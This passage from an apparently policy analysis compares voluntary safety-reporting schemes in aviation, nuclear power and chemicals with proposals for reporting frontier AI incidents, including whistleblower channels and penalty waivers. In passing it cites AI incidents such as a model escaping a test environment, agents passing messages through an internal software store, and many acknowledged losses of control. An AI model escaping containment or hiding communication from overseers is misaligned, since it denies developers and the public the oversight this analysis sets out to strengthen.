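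|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporters | Names removed, some penalties waived | Reports kept among members | Little | Trade secrets only | Little |
| Recipient with no power to punish | NASA | INPO | No | No | For Forum members only |
| Shared damage from one accident | High | High | Moderate | Low | Uncertain |
| Known list of who or what is missing | People, but not incidents | All operators | All chemicals | No | Main companies, but not models |
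| Credible legal alternative | FAA enforcement | NRC regulation | Test rules, though slow | Distant | Narrow state laws |

The first two conditions seem to matter most when a report is an admission of failure. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has a reason to hide it, while a company with a 20-year-old toxicity study may never have had a reason to publish it. For routine product data, a public list of what is missing and a threat of regulation may be enough to get most companies to promise something. AI incident reports are more like the pilot's admission, and capability reports are more like the toxicity study, so they may need different schemes.

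**Protection and a trusted recipient.** EPA protected nanomaterial companies' trade secrets but offered no leniency to companies whose reports revealed that they had failed to file a legally required notice. AI developers face a similar risk. California used OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit, whereas members of INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety body, avoid bringing its documents into litigation. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential agreement is the nearest AI equivalent of INPO, but it has no known inspections or ratings.

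Removing names would also protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a rival could probably guess which one had a particular incident.

**Shared damage.** Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how self-regulation transformed safety in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. An accident at any nuclear plant can hurt every operator, as when the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led Germany to close its plants. A harmful nanomaterial was less likely to hurt its whole industry, because few people would have traced an illness back to it.

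AI is somewhere in between, because the Hugging Face attack prompted proposals for stricter rules that would affect every developer in California, but the state sued only OpenAI. Frontier developers also compete directly for customers, so one company's embarrassing incident may help its rivals. A much worse accident could give developers stronger reasons to cooperate, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but a reporting scheme set up in response would come too late to prevent that accident.

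Denison could publish the names of companies that made orphan chemicals because EPA had listed every chemical in the programme. Nobody could do the same for nanomaterials, or for the models that AI companies use only internally.

When voluntary reporting began in aviation and nuclear power, regulators already had detailed rules and the power to enforce them. EPA's power over existing nanomaterials was weaker and slower to use. California could soon provide a stronger legal alternative to voluntary reporting for AI if it adopts the governor's recommendations, but its current law doesn't cover most of the incidents that developers have disclosed.

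### Does it matter who does the reporting?

Aviation's high volume of safety reports depends on individuals, while nearly all AI reporting comes from companies. A pilot can report without asking the airline and gains personal protection by doing so. Several people may also see the same incident, so an airline can't easily keep them all quiet.

If five people witness an incident and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If only the company can report, with the same 30 per cent chance, the incident will probably stay hidden. Real witnesses influence one another and share an employer, so the advantage of letting them report would be smaller than this, but it could still be large.

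A similar system for AI would let an engineer send a confidential report to a neutral body when a model escapes a test environment or an alert goes unanswered. California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general and federal authorities, but both can investigate or sue the employer. An engineer who wants to warn other developers without starting a case against their own company has nowhere suitable to report. The details of a report might also easily identify an engineer on a small team, so the recipient would have to remove more than a name.

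### Would protection shield negligence?

Waiving penalties for companies that report their own violations could let careless ones escape punishment. The FAA's waiver allows some of this, because a pilot who breaks a rule through ordinary carelessness can avoid a fine by reporting the incident to NASA. In exchange, NASA learns about hazards that might otherwise stay hidden until a fatal accident.

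But the FAA's conditions exclude the worst cases, and most of those conditions would suit AI. A waiver that excluded crimes and harm to outsiders probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have covered the OpenAI agents' exchange of messages through an internal software store, which harmed no outsiders.

The FAA's deadline also has a stricter starting point than California's. It runs from when the person knew or *should have known* about the violation, while California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the FAA's wording, a regulator could refuse protection for a case like OpenAI's cryptocurrency-wallet incident if it decided that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem sooner. Developers would therefore gain less by not looking for incidents.

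The five-year condition would be harder to copy. A pilot may go a whole career without a violation, but OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. A company running thousands of tests might lose its protection after the first finding against it and then have no reason to report the next incident. Lawmakers could instead withdraw protection from a company that repeats a failure it promised to fix.

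An AI regulator could waive its own penalties, as the FAA does with fines and suspensions, and still leave injured people free to sue for compensation. Developers would find this protection less attractive than one that also covered lawsuits, which may worry them more than fines do.

### Has anyone built a protected channel for AI?

The main working example is the Forum's members-only agreement, but researchers have proposed broader systems. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power to recommend improvements to the Forum and a government-backed AI safety consortium.

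O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed proposal in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Dual-use capabilities are dangerous capabilities that may also help defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws. A coordinator inside the US government would receive reports of these capabilities from developers and independent researchers, then pass the important ones to agencies that could respond. For example, if a developer found that its unreleased model could attack critical infrastructure, it could work with the government to strengthen that infrastructure using the model before releasing it.

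The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately before publishing it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted some reports to be mandatory and others voluntary. They also warned that vague definitions could lead companies afraid of liability to report too much and those unsure of their legal protection to report too little.

Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have appointed such a coordinator. The proposal built on federal reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House framework for testing new models may do part of the coordinator's job, but the public cannot tell because the framework is secret.

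Kolt and colleagues add that a government recipient needs tight security, technical expertise, the power to act and enough independence to be impartial. NASA's success suggests that the power to act can be a drawback if it includes the power to punish. One way to avoid this is to have a neutral body collect reports and send warnings without names to a regulator.

The Forum's slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. They also advise against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This concern is reasonable, since a developer might not warn its rivals about a flaw if doing so created a new legal obligation. But a private channel should not let developers avoid existing obligations.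 INPO's rule would prevent this. Its members can share problems in confidence, but a defect that the law requires them to report must still reach the regulator.
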